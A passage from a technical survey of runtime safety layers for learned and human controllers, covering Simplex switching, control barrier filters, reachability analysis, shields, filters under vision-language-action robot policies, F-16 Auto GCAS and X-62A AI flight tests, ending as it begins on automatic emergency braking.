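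If the first stored sequence is safe, the plant always has a safe plan to follow, because the module only replaces one safe plan with another, so even a useless fallback controller can't cause an accident. A module that rejected everything would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the upper controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable and the module and the fallback controller are as good as possible.

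A test of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback controller used neural networks from a drone collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet (53 metres) of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

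A margin of half a foot was enough because the decision module made its predictions with the simulation's own model of the aircraft. Real aircraft would need a larger margin. The module can allow for errors by predicting a set of possible states instead of a single path, and in a test with seven simulated robots this took about 2 milliseconds. But someone still has to decide how large the errors can be, so much of what would have to be proved about the fallback controller must instead be proved about the model of the plant.

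### Learned controllers on real machines

Two recent studies tried Simplex on physical hardware with neural networks as upper controllers. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran both controllers on one chip but kept them apart with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. Only the safe side could reach the motors. If the network's output was late, the safe side switched to its own controller instead of waiting, which meets Sha's timeliness condition.

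Nesti and colleagues' first machine was an inverted pendulum. The decision module switched to the fallback controller when the state left the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1, and returned control when xᵀPx fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard enough that the network began to lose control, the fallback controller recovered it. However, the module checked only the current state, not the state the next command would lead to. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs that prediction. They left it out because computing time was limited, the ellipsoid was a coarse underestimate of the recoverable set, and the omission had never caused a problem in their experiments. Nobody proved that the underestimate would always make up for the missing prediction.

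The second machine was a rover driving down a corridor. Its safety layer used laser distance readings to cap the speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second as obstacles came closer, and finally to stop the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the layer triggered a stop within one 0.1-second sensor cycle. The researchers kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about 2 metres wide. Nesti and colleagues considered this acceptable partly because the network couldn't command more than 1 metre per second. Part of the safety argument therefore depends on the upper controller, a dependence Simplex is meant to avoid. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed, the rover finished the course without a safety stop, but only one run was reported.

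In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) studied how much a poor estimate of the recoverable set restricts the upper controller. Their robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path. They computed in advance which states each of two fallback controllers could recover from at different path curvatures. During a run, the decision module therefore had to consider only the curves just ahead, and it could choose whichever fallback controller suited the situation.

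The simulation reversed the upper controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per set-up. With only the faster fallback controller, the module took over when the robot was on average 0.392 metres off the path. With both fallback controllers, it took over at 0.439 metres, which gave the upper controller about 12% more room. The robot never went more than 1 metre off the path.

The real robot did much worse at first. The proof assumed that the module needed to predict only one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead, but the mathematical model left out effects such as wheel slip. Jäger and colleagues lengthened the prediction until the violations stopped. With both fallback controllers available, on circular paths of three different curvatures, the results were:

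| Prediction time | Times the fallback took over | Safety violations | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 12 | 8 | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 s | 16 | 9 | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 43 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 24 | 0 | 0.6 m |

The effect premise failed here because the fallback controller's commands did not have the effects assumed in the model. The longer prediction worked, but the researchers chose it by trial and error, so the evidence for it is a count of successes. Including the runs with a single fallback controller, the 0.75-second setting had no violations in 70 interventions, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of around 4% per intervention.

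Finally, they trained a neural network to imitate a human driver and used it as the main controller. In three runs on an urban test track, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the fallback controllers took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds per step on average and 4.13 at most, out of the 50 available.

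### Learned perception inside the safety layer

In these designs the decision module uses information from sensors and conventional software. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, ask when it may also use the output of a neural network. Their safety layer for a self-driving car uses a laser and a geometric method guaranteed to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. By itself, this layer also brakes for obstacles in neighbouring lanes. A network that recognises lane markings could prevent that. The layer also lets the upper controller propose a new action before overriding it.

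Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer may use a learned component, here a lane detector, if no information flows between it and the learned obstacle detector whose failures the layer guards against. If the obstacle detector fails but the lane detector works, the guarantee is as strong as before. The layer may not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, because a single fault could then cause errors in both.

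The guarantee doesn't cover both detectors failing at once, and the new design is weaker in that case. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault directly causes a dangerous decision, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane-detection fault misleads the safety layer. If both detectors fail, the probability of a dangerous decision is f₁ with a safety layer that ignores lanes and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with one that uses them. If f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5, these probabilities are 10% and about 33%, compared with 55% for a car with no safety layer.

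How much this matters depends on how often the detectors fail together. The proof can treat them as independent even if they use the same camera and laser data, so one bad set of readings could mislead both. The proof also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still. Bansal and colleagues note that it still holds for obstacles moving away from the car, but it does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

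## Safety filters that correct the commands of learned policies

A safety filter can edit a command, whereas a Simplex decision module can only accept or replace it. If a robot is heading diagonally towards a wall, a braking fallback stops it, but a filter can slow its approach without changing its motion along the wall. Some researchers use the term "safety filter" more broadly. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on assisting human racing drivers, uses it for any supervisor that adjusts planned actions to prevent a catastrophic failure, so switching is one kind of filtering.

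*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares switching away from the upper controller at the last recoverable moment with making small corrections to its commands. Switching this late restricts the upper controller least in principle, but it risks the rapid alternation between controllers that Phan and colleagues' margin was meant to prevent. Small corrections give smoother motion.

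### The barrier condition

Most correcting filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to Nagumo's proof in the 1940s that the plant stays in the safe set exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the edge. A filter that enforced only this condition would let a robot move at any speed until it reached the edge, then require it to stop instantly.

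The modern condition applies throughout the safe set and tightens gradually. If ḣ is the rate at which h changes, every command must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. To see why this is enough, multiply h by e^(γt). The product changes at the rate e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), which the condition keeps at or above zero, so the product never falls below its starting value, h(0). Therefore

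h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt),

and a plant that starts with h above zero keeps it there.

Suppose a robot obeys speed commands instantly, and let h be its distance d from a wall. If it approaches at speed v, then ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ γd. At 0.5 metres, with γ = 1 per second, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. The filter reduces a command of 0.8 to 0.5 and passes a command of 0.3 unchanged. If the policy keeps commanding 0.8, the robot will be 18 centimetres from the wall after one second and 2.5 centimetres after three.

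A larger γ makes the filter act later. With γ = 5, the filter allows the 0.8 command until the robot is 16 centimetres away, but the robot must then slow down at 4 metres per second squared. If it can brake at only 2, it can't keep to the limit, and distance alone no longer works as a barrier function. The definition therefore requires that in every state some available command satisfies the inequality, which is the escape premise in mathematical form.

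A better choice for this robot is h = d − v²/2b, the gap that would remain if it braked at its maximum deceleration b. If u is the commanded acceleration, then ḣ = −v(1 + u/b), and the condition becomes

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

At the edge, where h = 0, this requires a deceleration of b, which the brakes can deliver.

For a plant whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, the filter takes the policy's command u_p and solves a small optimisation problem:

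minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x).

The gradient ∇h gives the change in h for a small change in each state variable. Since u enters the constraint linearly, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in milliseconds. With one constraint and no limits on u, a formula gives the answer, which is the permitted command nearest to u_p. For the first robot, the filter reduces the commanded speed towards the wall from 0.8 to 0.5 metres per second and leaves the speed along the wall at 0.6.

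The filter needs the current state, a model of the plant and a valid h. The size of the optimisation grows with the number of commands and constraints, and it needs no grid of states, so it takes little computation even for a plant with many state variables. Finding h is harder. Wang and colleagues note that formulas exist for plants with special structure, and that limits on the commands complicate the design.

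### Filters from reachability analysis

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis calculates a suitable function instead of leaving the designer to guess one. The designer supplies a model of the plant, the limits on its commands, and a function l(x) that measures the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state and is negative inside the unsafe set. The analysis then finds

V(x) = max over all control sequences of (min over all future times of l).

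V is the plant's closest approach to danger under the best possible control. If V(x) is negative, no controller can prevent a violation. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form the largest safe set, whereas a Simplex recoverable set contains only the states that one fallback controller can keep safe. For the robot with limited brakes, the best control is to brake fully, which gives V = d − v²/2b, the same function as before. V also defines a fallback controller that always picks the command that raises V fastest.

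*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) accounts for disturbances by treating the problem as a game. The controller tries to keep the plant safe, while an opponent who sees each of its moves chooses the disturbance, such as the wind or another aircraft's manoeuvres. The result holds for the worst disturbance within the assumed limits. The tutorial also describes a quadrotor that learned to fly by trial and error under a safety filter of this kind. The quadrotor didn't crash, even though the safety analysis modelled it as a point mass. The filter also intervened when new observations cast doubt on the model.

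The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The standard method works backwards from the unsafe states on a grid. With M values for each of n state variables, the grid has Mⁿ points, so the computation grows exponentially with n, though only linearly with the length of time considered, according to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026). At 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and five need 10 billion. A robot arm with seven joint angles and seven joint speeds would need 10²⁸. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) reported that problems became intractable at about five variables. By 2017, researchers had handled ten variables for a quadrotor near hover by splitting its dynamics into smaller linked problems.

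### Shields for rules about time

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that enforces such rules by blocking unsafe actions, both while a program learns by trial and error and afterwards.

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" (G) and "at the next step" (X). The rule for closing the valve is

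G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

Software then builds the shield in four steps:

1. It translates the rules into a machine with finitely many states.
2. It combines this with a coarse model of everything the tank might do, which the engineers supply.
3. It treats the combination as a game in which the environment chooses the next water level and the learner chooses the valve setting.
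4. It finds every state from which the learner can avoid breaking a rule forever, and permits only actions that are certain to lead to such states.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield blocks commands to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres.

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions in advance, or it can replace the learner's choice if that choice is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on. Phan and colleagues saw this with the pendulum networks they trained only on replacement commands.

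Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, in the sense that a shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. The replacement can be any safe action, whereas a barrier filter chooses the safe action closest to the original.

A shield needs the rules and the coarse model, but not the rewards or the exact probabilities of events. If the model divides each of n variables into k levels, it can have kⁿ states, so the computation required again grows exponentially with n. However, n counts only the variables that matter to the rules. The tank's shield can ignore the heater's energy use, which the learner has to discover. The model must also cover everything that can happen in the real system. If the inlet could deliver 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could make the tank overflow.

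### Experiments with vision-language-action models

Since late 2025, several groups have put barrier filters under vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn mostly from demonstrations and often knock over objects unrelated to the task. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulated test called SafeLIBERO, in which a robot arm carries out 16 household tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. All four experiments below used the policy π0.5 without retraining it for the filter.

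Hu and colleagues' filter, AEGIS, asks a separate vision-language model to name the most dangerous obstacle. A detector finds that object in the camera images, and software fits an ellipsoid around it. The filter then keeps this ellipsoid apart from another around the robot's hand. The later filters extend this design:

- Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, track moving objects and treat everything except the policy's target as an obstacle.
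- Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, protects the wrist and forearm as well as the hand, with five ellipsoids.
- Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and any object it is holding.

The table gives the percentage of episodes with each outcome, without and with the filter. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages across the four task groups with moving obstacles.

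| Experiment | Obstacles | Collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | still | 82.9 → 31.1 | 57.8 → 67.5 | not reported |
| Park and colleagues | moving | 76.3 → 26.9 | 69.4 → 69.1 | 21.4 → 55.8 |
| Agarwal | five moving conditions, one still | 65.6 → 27.3 | 62.9 → 61.4 | 29.4 → 50.4 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | still | 76.9 → 8.8 | 49.1 → 55.5 | 18.3 → 52.1 |

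The groups counted collisions differently, so the rows are not directly comparable. Agarwal, for example, counted any episode in which the obstacle moved more than a millimetre. Counting only recorded contacts between robot and obstacle lowers Agarwal's figures to 53.9% without the filter and 13.2% with it.

All four filters prevented most collisions, and on average none greatly reduced task completion. Completion rose when the obstacles were still, partly because an unfiltered arm often knocks an obstacle into a position where it hides the target. But these results fall far short of a guarantee. Hu and colleagues' filtered episodes lasted about 13 seconds on average, so a collision rate of 31% means one episode with a collision for every 41 seconds of operation. The scenes were designed to provoke collisions, but safety engineers usually rate protective functions in dangerous failures per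 million hours or more.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't hit the obstacle, provided the cameras and software have identified it correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, and some to parts of the arm that the filter didn't cover. Agarwal's tests suggest that better perception alone would not be enough. In the condition where the obstacle moved furthest, the filter's collision rate was 22.4%, and it was still 18.4% when Agarwal gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion.

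Several other simplifications may explain the rest. Agarwal's filter doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm, only approximates how the arm's links will move, and ignores the obstacle's motion between updates. When no command satisfies all its constraints, it carries out the policy's original command, so it stops correcting the policy when the danger may be greatest. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop in that situation. In a research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest combining this section's approach with the previous section's. A filter would correct local violations, and a verified controller would take over for more serious problems.

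Wilkinson and colleagues' filter had the lowest collision rate. Their software divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation, ∇²h = f, with f negative and h set to zero on every obstacle surface. This makes h positive throughout the free space, so one function covers every obstacle. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm. With extra points on the object in the robot's hand, the filter avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes, compared with 76.7% without them.

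This grid covers three-dimensional space instead of the arm's joint angles and speeds, which keeps the computation manageable, but smaller cells still slow it down. On a graphics processor, a full update took 6.5 milliseconds with 3-centimetre cells and about 2 seconds with half-centimetre cells. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore use 1-centimetre cells only around the task and 3-centimetre cells elsewhere, so an update takes 8.5 milliseconds.

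They also tested AEGIS under their own rules. It collided three times as often as their filter but completed more tasks, 68.1% against 55.5%. Most of the difference came from tasks AEGIS completed despite a collision. The two completed about the same share of tasks without a collision, 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for their filter.

Filters can also keep a policy from finishing its task, and can even bring the robot to a standstill. With AEGIS, the completion rate on long tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that a filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and that the policy may then fail to recover. When Agarwal's filter protected the whole forearm in scenes with still obstacles, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but didn't finish its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

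There is less evidence from physical robots. In Agarwal's trials, a small arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without. In a trial by Wilkinson and colleagues, an arm moved a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball kept getting in its way. The barrier function stayed positive throughout, but the demonstration doesn't give a failure rate.

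### When the filter is itself learned

The inequality in these filters is short enough to check by hand, but neural networks often identify the obstacles it uses. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, Agarwal's vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter solved its optimisation correctly but protected the wrong object.

Park and colleagues' filter depends even more on learned components, because it gets the target from the policy it is supposed to constrain. They found that one attention head, a small part of π0.5's network, reliably focuses on the object the policy is about to reach for. The filter uses this signal to decide which object not to treat as an obstacle. If no object stands out, it sensibly treats everything as an obstacle. But if the policy confidently reaches for the wrong object, the filter will exempt that object too, so a single error can make both the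 policy and the filter fail. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' rule for learned components in a safety layer was meant to exclude this kind of dependence.

In other filters, h is a neural network. Engineers may choose one because the plant has too many variables for a grid, or because nobody can write the danger down as a formula. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of the second problem, in which a filter changes an AI assistant's cooking advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Wang and colleagues recommend learned functions when the state has many variables, and reinforcement learning when engineers can run the system but have no equations for it.

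One view is that such a filter is no longer simple or checkable. Its guarantee requires the barrier condition to hold at every state in the safe set, and a network may violate that condition at untested states. If engineers test 10,000 random states and find no violation, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of states violate it, but any such states might all lie near the edge of the safe set, where the filter matters most. Wang and colleagues call these barrier functions safety certificates, but warn that the name doesn't mean they are easy to verify. Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar objection to filters that learn from a model of the world, because such filters can protect only as well as the model allows.

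The opposing view is that h only has to satisfy the condition, however it was found. If a neural network had proposed d − v²/2b for the braking robot, the same few lines of algebra would have confirmed it. Zheng and colleagues apply this principle to AI-generated safety components in general. A model may propose a monitor or a constraint, but an independent checker has to verify it before anyone relies on it. The engineers then have to trust the specification and the checker, but not the model.

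The second view is right in principle, but it helps only when someone has completed the check. This may be practical for a plant with two or three variables, but for an arm with fourteen, it would mean checking a grid of 10²⁸ states, the same obstacle that made a learned function attractive. Unless engineers can prove the condition another way, a learned filter has been tested but not verified. It can still reduce collisions, but in a Simplex system it belongs with the upper controller, above a smaller layer that engineers have checked.

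## Automatic ground-collision avoidance beneath pilots and flight software

Fighter aircraft provide a long field test of a small, checked safety layer. Since 2014, US F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies one fixed recovery manoeuvre and gives control back. The pilot is the upper controller, and the layer contains no neural network.

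The system targets accidents in which a working aircraft hits the ground, which the military calls controlled flight into terrain. The pilot may be distracted, may have lost track of which way is up, or may have passed out in a hard turn. Weber, writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Older systems only warn the pilot. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to open-source versions of the system, points out that a warning doesn't help a pilot who is disoriented or can't control the aircraft.

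The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes a student pilot who passed out after manoeuvres of up to 8.4 g. The jet began a steep dive from 17,000 feet with its afterburner on. The instructor, who had no way to move the student's controls, shouted "Two, recover!" over the radio three times. Auto GCAS took over when the jet was flying at 650 knots and had fallen to around 8,700 feet. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

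### How the system decides when to pull up

The guide divides the system into a monitor, which predicts collisions, and a controller, which flies the recovery. A companion page, the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Details*, explains how the monitor compares the predicted path with the ground. Together they work as follows:

1. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
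2. For each point on that path, it looks up the highest ground within a surrounding circle on a stored map. The radius of the circle is the uncertainty in the aircraft's horizontal position.
3. It adds a buffer for errors in the measured state, the predicted path and the map, and for the height lost while the computers work.
4. If the path clears the ground and the buffer everywhere, the monitor does nothing. Otherwise, the controller rolls the wings level and pulls up, at about 5 g in the F-16 according to Fighter Sweep.

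If z(t) is the predicted height at time t, T(t) the highest ground in the circle and B the buffer, the recovery starts when

min over t of (z(t) − T(t)) ≤ B.

This is the Simplex switching rule, with the pull-up as the fallback controller.

The height needed for a recovery varies enormously. In a simple model with constant speed V, a pull-up at n times gravity from a dive at angle γ loses a height of

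(V²/g) ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

An aircraft diving at 650 knots and 55 degrees loses about 3,800 feet in a 5 g pull-up, plus about 900 feet for every second it spends rolling its wings level first. At half the speed, the pull-up would take only about 950 feet. A system that started every recovery at the same height would therefore either act too late in a fast dive or interrupt ordinary low flying.

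The system depends on a terrain map and accurate data on the aircraft's position to detect the ground. The map had to fit on board, and Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* reports that engineers compressed the terrain data by a factor of 2,000 to 8,000.

Fighters can rely on a single manoeuvre because their engines let them climb steeply. Larger transport aircraft and small civilian ones climb less well but can often turn quickly, so the FAA VAIL Project gives their systems at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The recoverable set then includes every state from which at least one manoeuvre works, so the layer can wait longer before intervening. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* describes versions with three and five paths. They wait until every path leads to a collision,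 allowing for a safety margin, and then fly the one on which the collision would come last.

### Why avoiding the collision comes third

The FAA VAIL Project lists three requirements in order of priority, and says the F-16 system uses the same order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot's flying.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The system switches itself off if it can't verify its attitude data, which describe how the aircraft is tilted, because an aircraft that pulls "up" while upside down flies into the ground. An emergency stop circuit, by contrast, stops the machine if a wire breaks, because stopping is usually safe. Boeing's MCAS, which pushed airliners' noses down in response to false sensor readings, caused the kind of harm the first requirement is meant to prevent.

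The second requirement is meant to keep the system switched on. If it often took control during normal flying, pilots would turn it off and lose its protection. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) also ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

Auto GCAS acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have manoeuvred, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). Pilots who fly low on purpose should therefore pull up before the system does. A warning has to come earlier, when many of the pilots who hear it are in no danger, because a pilot needs time to understand it and respond. In the student's dive, the aircraft would have lost about 1,800 feet during two seconds of reaction time. Because Auto GCAS acts so late, only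 the buffer remains to absorb errors in its prediction.

Pilots also wanted final authority over their aircraft, so the team testing an early version of the system let them override it at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that testing changed the team's mind. Mark Skoog, one of the engineers, found that even a slight override in the wrong direction could send the aircraft through the height limit, a mistake that a disoriented pilot is likely to make.

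Descriptions of the later system differ on whether the pilot can override it. EAA's *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (2018) describes it as locking the pilot's controls until the aircraft has cleared the terrain, while Defence Blog mentions a pilot override. Both could be right if the override requires a deliberate action and pressure on the stick has no effect. In that case, a pilot could stop the system on purpose, but not by moving the stick in confusion.

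### Saves and the crashes it cannot prevent

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's earlier *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive but harder when the pilot might have recovered in time.

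The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no controlled flight into terrain in the first eight years after installation. This is strong evidence that the system works, but it doesn't establish a precise success rate. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents. Eleven successes without a failure would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 24% per emergency, so the 98% figure must come from other evidence.

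By Weber's figures, a 98% success rate would prevent about 74% of F-16 pilot deaths but only about 25% of aircraft losses, because most losses have other causes. Cohen (2024), in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, reports an accident in which the jet had partially lost power. Auto GCAS depends on trustworthy instruments and an aircraft that can still fly the pull-up, and a failure on board can compromise either.

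Other fleets are adopting the system. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Weber expects it to eventually protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft. The US Navy plans to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s.

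### From a recovery system to a certification route

Auto GCAS protects an aircraft without anyone having to prove that the pilot is reliable. Aviation engineers hoped to certify complicated software in the same way. In 2014, Barron Associates presented slides on a three-year programme funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory. The company argued that existing methods couldn't certify highly complex autonomous systems to the required level. It extended Simplex so that the whole assembly counts as certified if the monitor and the fallback are certified, even with an uncertified controller inside it.

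The programme applied this at several levels, from the loops that keep an aircraft stable to the software that plans its mission. Each level had a contract stating its assumptions and guarantees. The flight management level, for example, assumed valid inputs and working control loops beneath it, and guaranteed that the aircraft would stay safely positioned. A monitor checked the contract during flight.

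The slides also describe the interacting monitors as "highly complex", which weakens the argument that the safety layer is easier to check than the software above it. The contracts for the lower levels were filled in, but the one for mission planning was still to be determined, and it is much harder to specify when a mission has gone wrong than when an aircraft is unstable.

The standards body ASTM later issued guidance based on this pattern. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* identifies ASTM F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. It describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly.

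Recommendations aren't approval, though. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said in April 2024 that aircraft under machine-learned control had no pathway to flight certification.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

By then, Valpiani's school had flown machine-learned agents on the X-62A VISTA, an experimental two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. A 2022 upgrade let the aircraft run machine-learned models but left the trips unchanged.

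*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a hypothetical flight test that combines several such protections. A neural network steers an aircraft back into formation, and a filter corrects commands that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of its permitted area. Safety trips can switch the network off, and a human pilot is ready to take over. The plan also tests the filter beneath a scripted controller, so that engineers can trigger it deliberately instead of waiting for the network to make a mistake.

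AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The agents came from two programmes, one run by the laboratory and one by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023, agents flew practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The pilots on board the X-62A could disengage the agent but never had to during the dogfights.

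The AI dogfighting agents had learned by trial and error in simulations with no rule against overloading the airframe, so they could win with manoeuvres that might have broken a real aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that engineers added structural limits before the live flights.

The flights illustrate one advantage of a fixed layer, which is that the software above it can change quickly. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, sometimes revising it within a day, while the old safety trips stayed in place. The flights are weaker evidence that the layer can contain a bad agent. The pilots never used their switch, which suggests that the agents flew well but doesn't show that the protection would work if needed.

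Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a safety layer on the same aircraft to a harder test in September 2024. The upper controller was a human pilot with instructions to try to break the limits. Their filter predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn now, and calculates h, the smallest margin to any limit along that path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the one for the turn:

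u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_turn, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)).

The constant β sets how sharply the filter takes over. λ rises from close to zero far from every limit, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the edge, where the aircraft flies the turn. When λ is 0.8, a pilot demand of 0 g and a turn requirement of 1 g produce a command of 0.8 g. Unlike the filters in the previous section, this one doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem.

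The filter completed all 14 test points over five flights. It kept the aircraft within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and held it beside a virtual boundary while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards that boundary. The aircraft did exceed the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as λ fluctuated.

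The filter also began to act relatively far from the floor, which the designers of Auto GCAS would have considered a flaw. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a danger that none of the filter's limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on their simplified model, which treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind.

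In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times over eight flights (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). A parallel programme installed a third-party agent and tested safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits that operators set. Neither Ryan nor the Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports how often those rules were triggered.

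People also remain part of the protection. Test pilots on the X-62A can disengage the agent, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). In July 2026, the Air Force and DARPA were flying another F-16, modified under the VENOM programme to carry AI agents. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes those tests as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that a person supervises the agent and can step in.

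## Automatic emergency braking beneath drivers and automated driving systems

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does for a car roughly what Auto GCAS does for a fighter jet. The driver is the upper controller, and AEB takes over for a second or two when a crash is close and the driver hasn't reacted. Nearly all new cars in the United States now have AEB, so researchers can study hundreds of thousands of crashes, compared with a dozen saves for Auto GCAS.

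### From a warning to full braking

A camera, a radar or both measure the position and speed of whatever is ahead. Software works out which objects lie in the car's path, then divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres behind a stationary one, would hit it in 2.5 seconds. As this time runs down, a typical system first sounds a warning. It then brakes partially, which slows the car and gets the driver's attention, and finally brakes as hard as it can.

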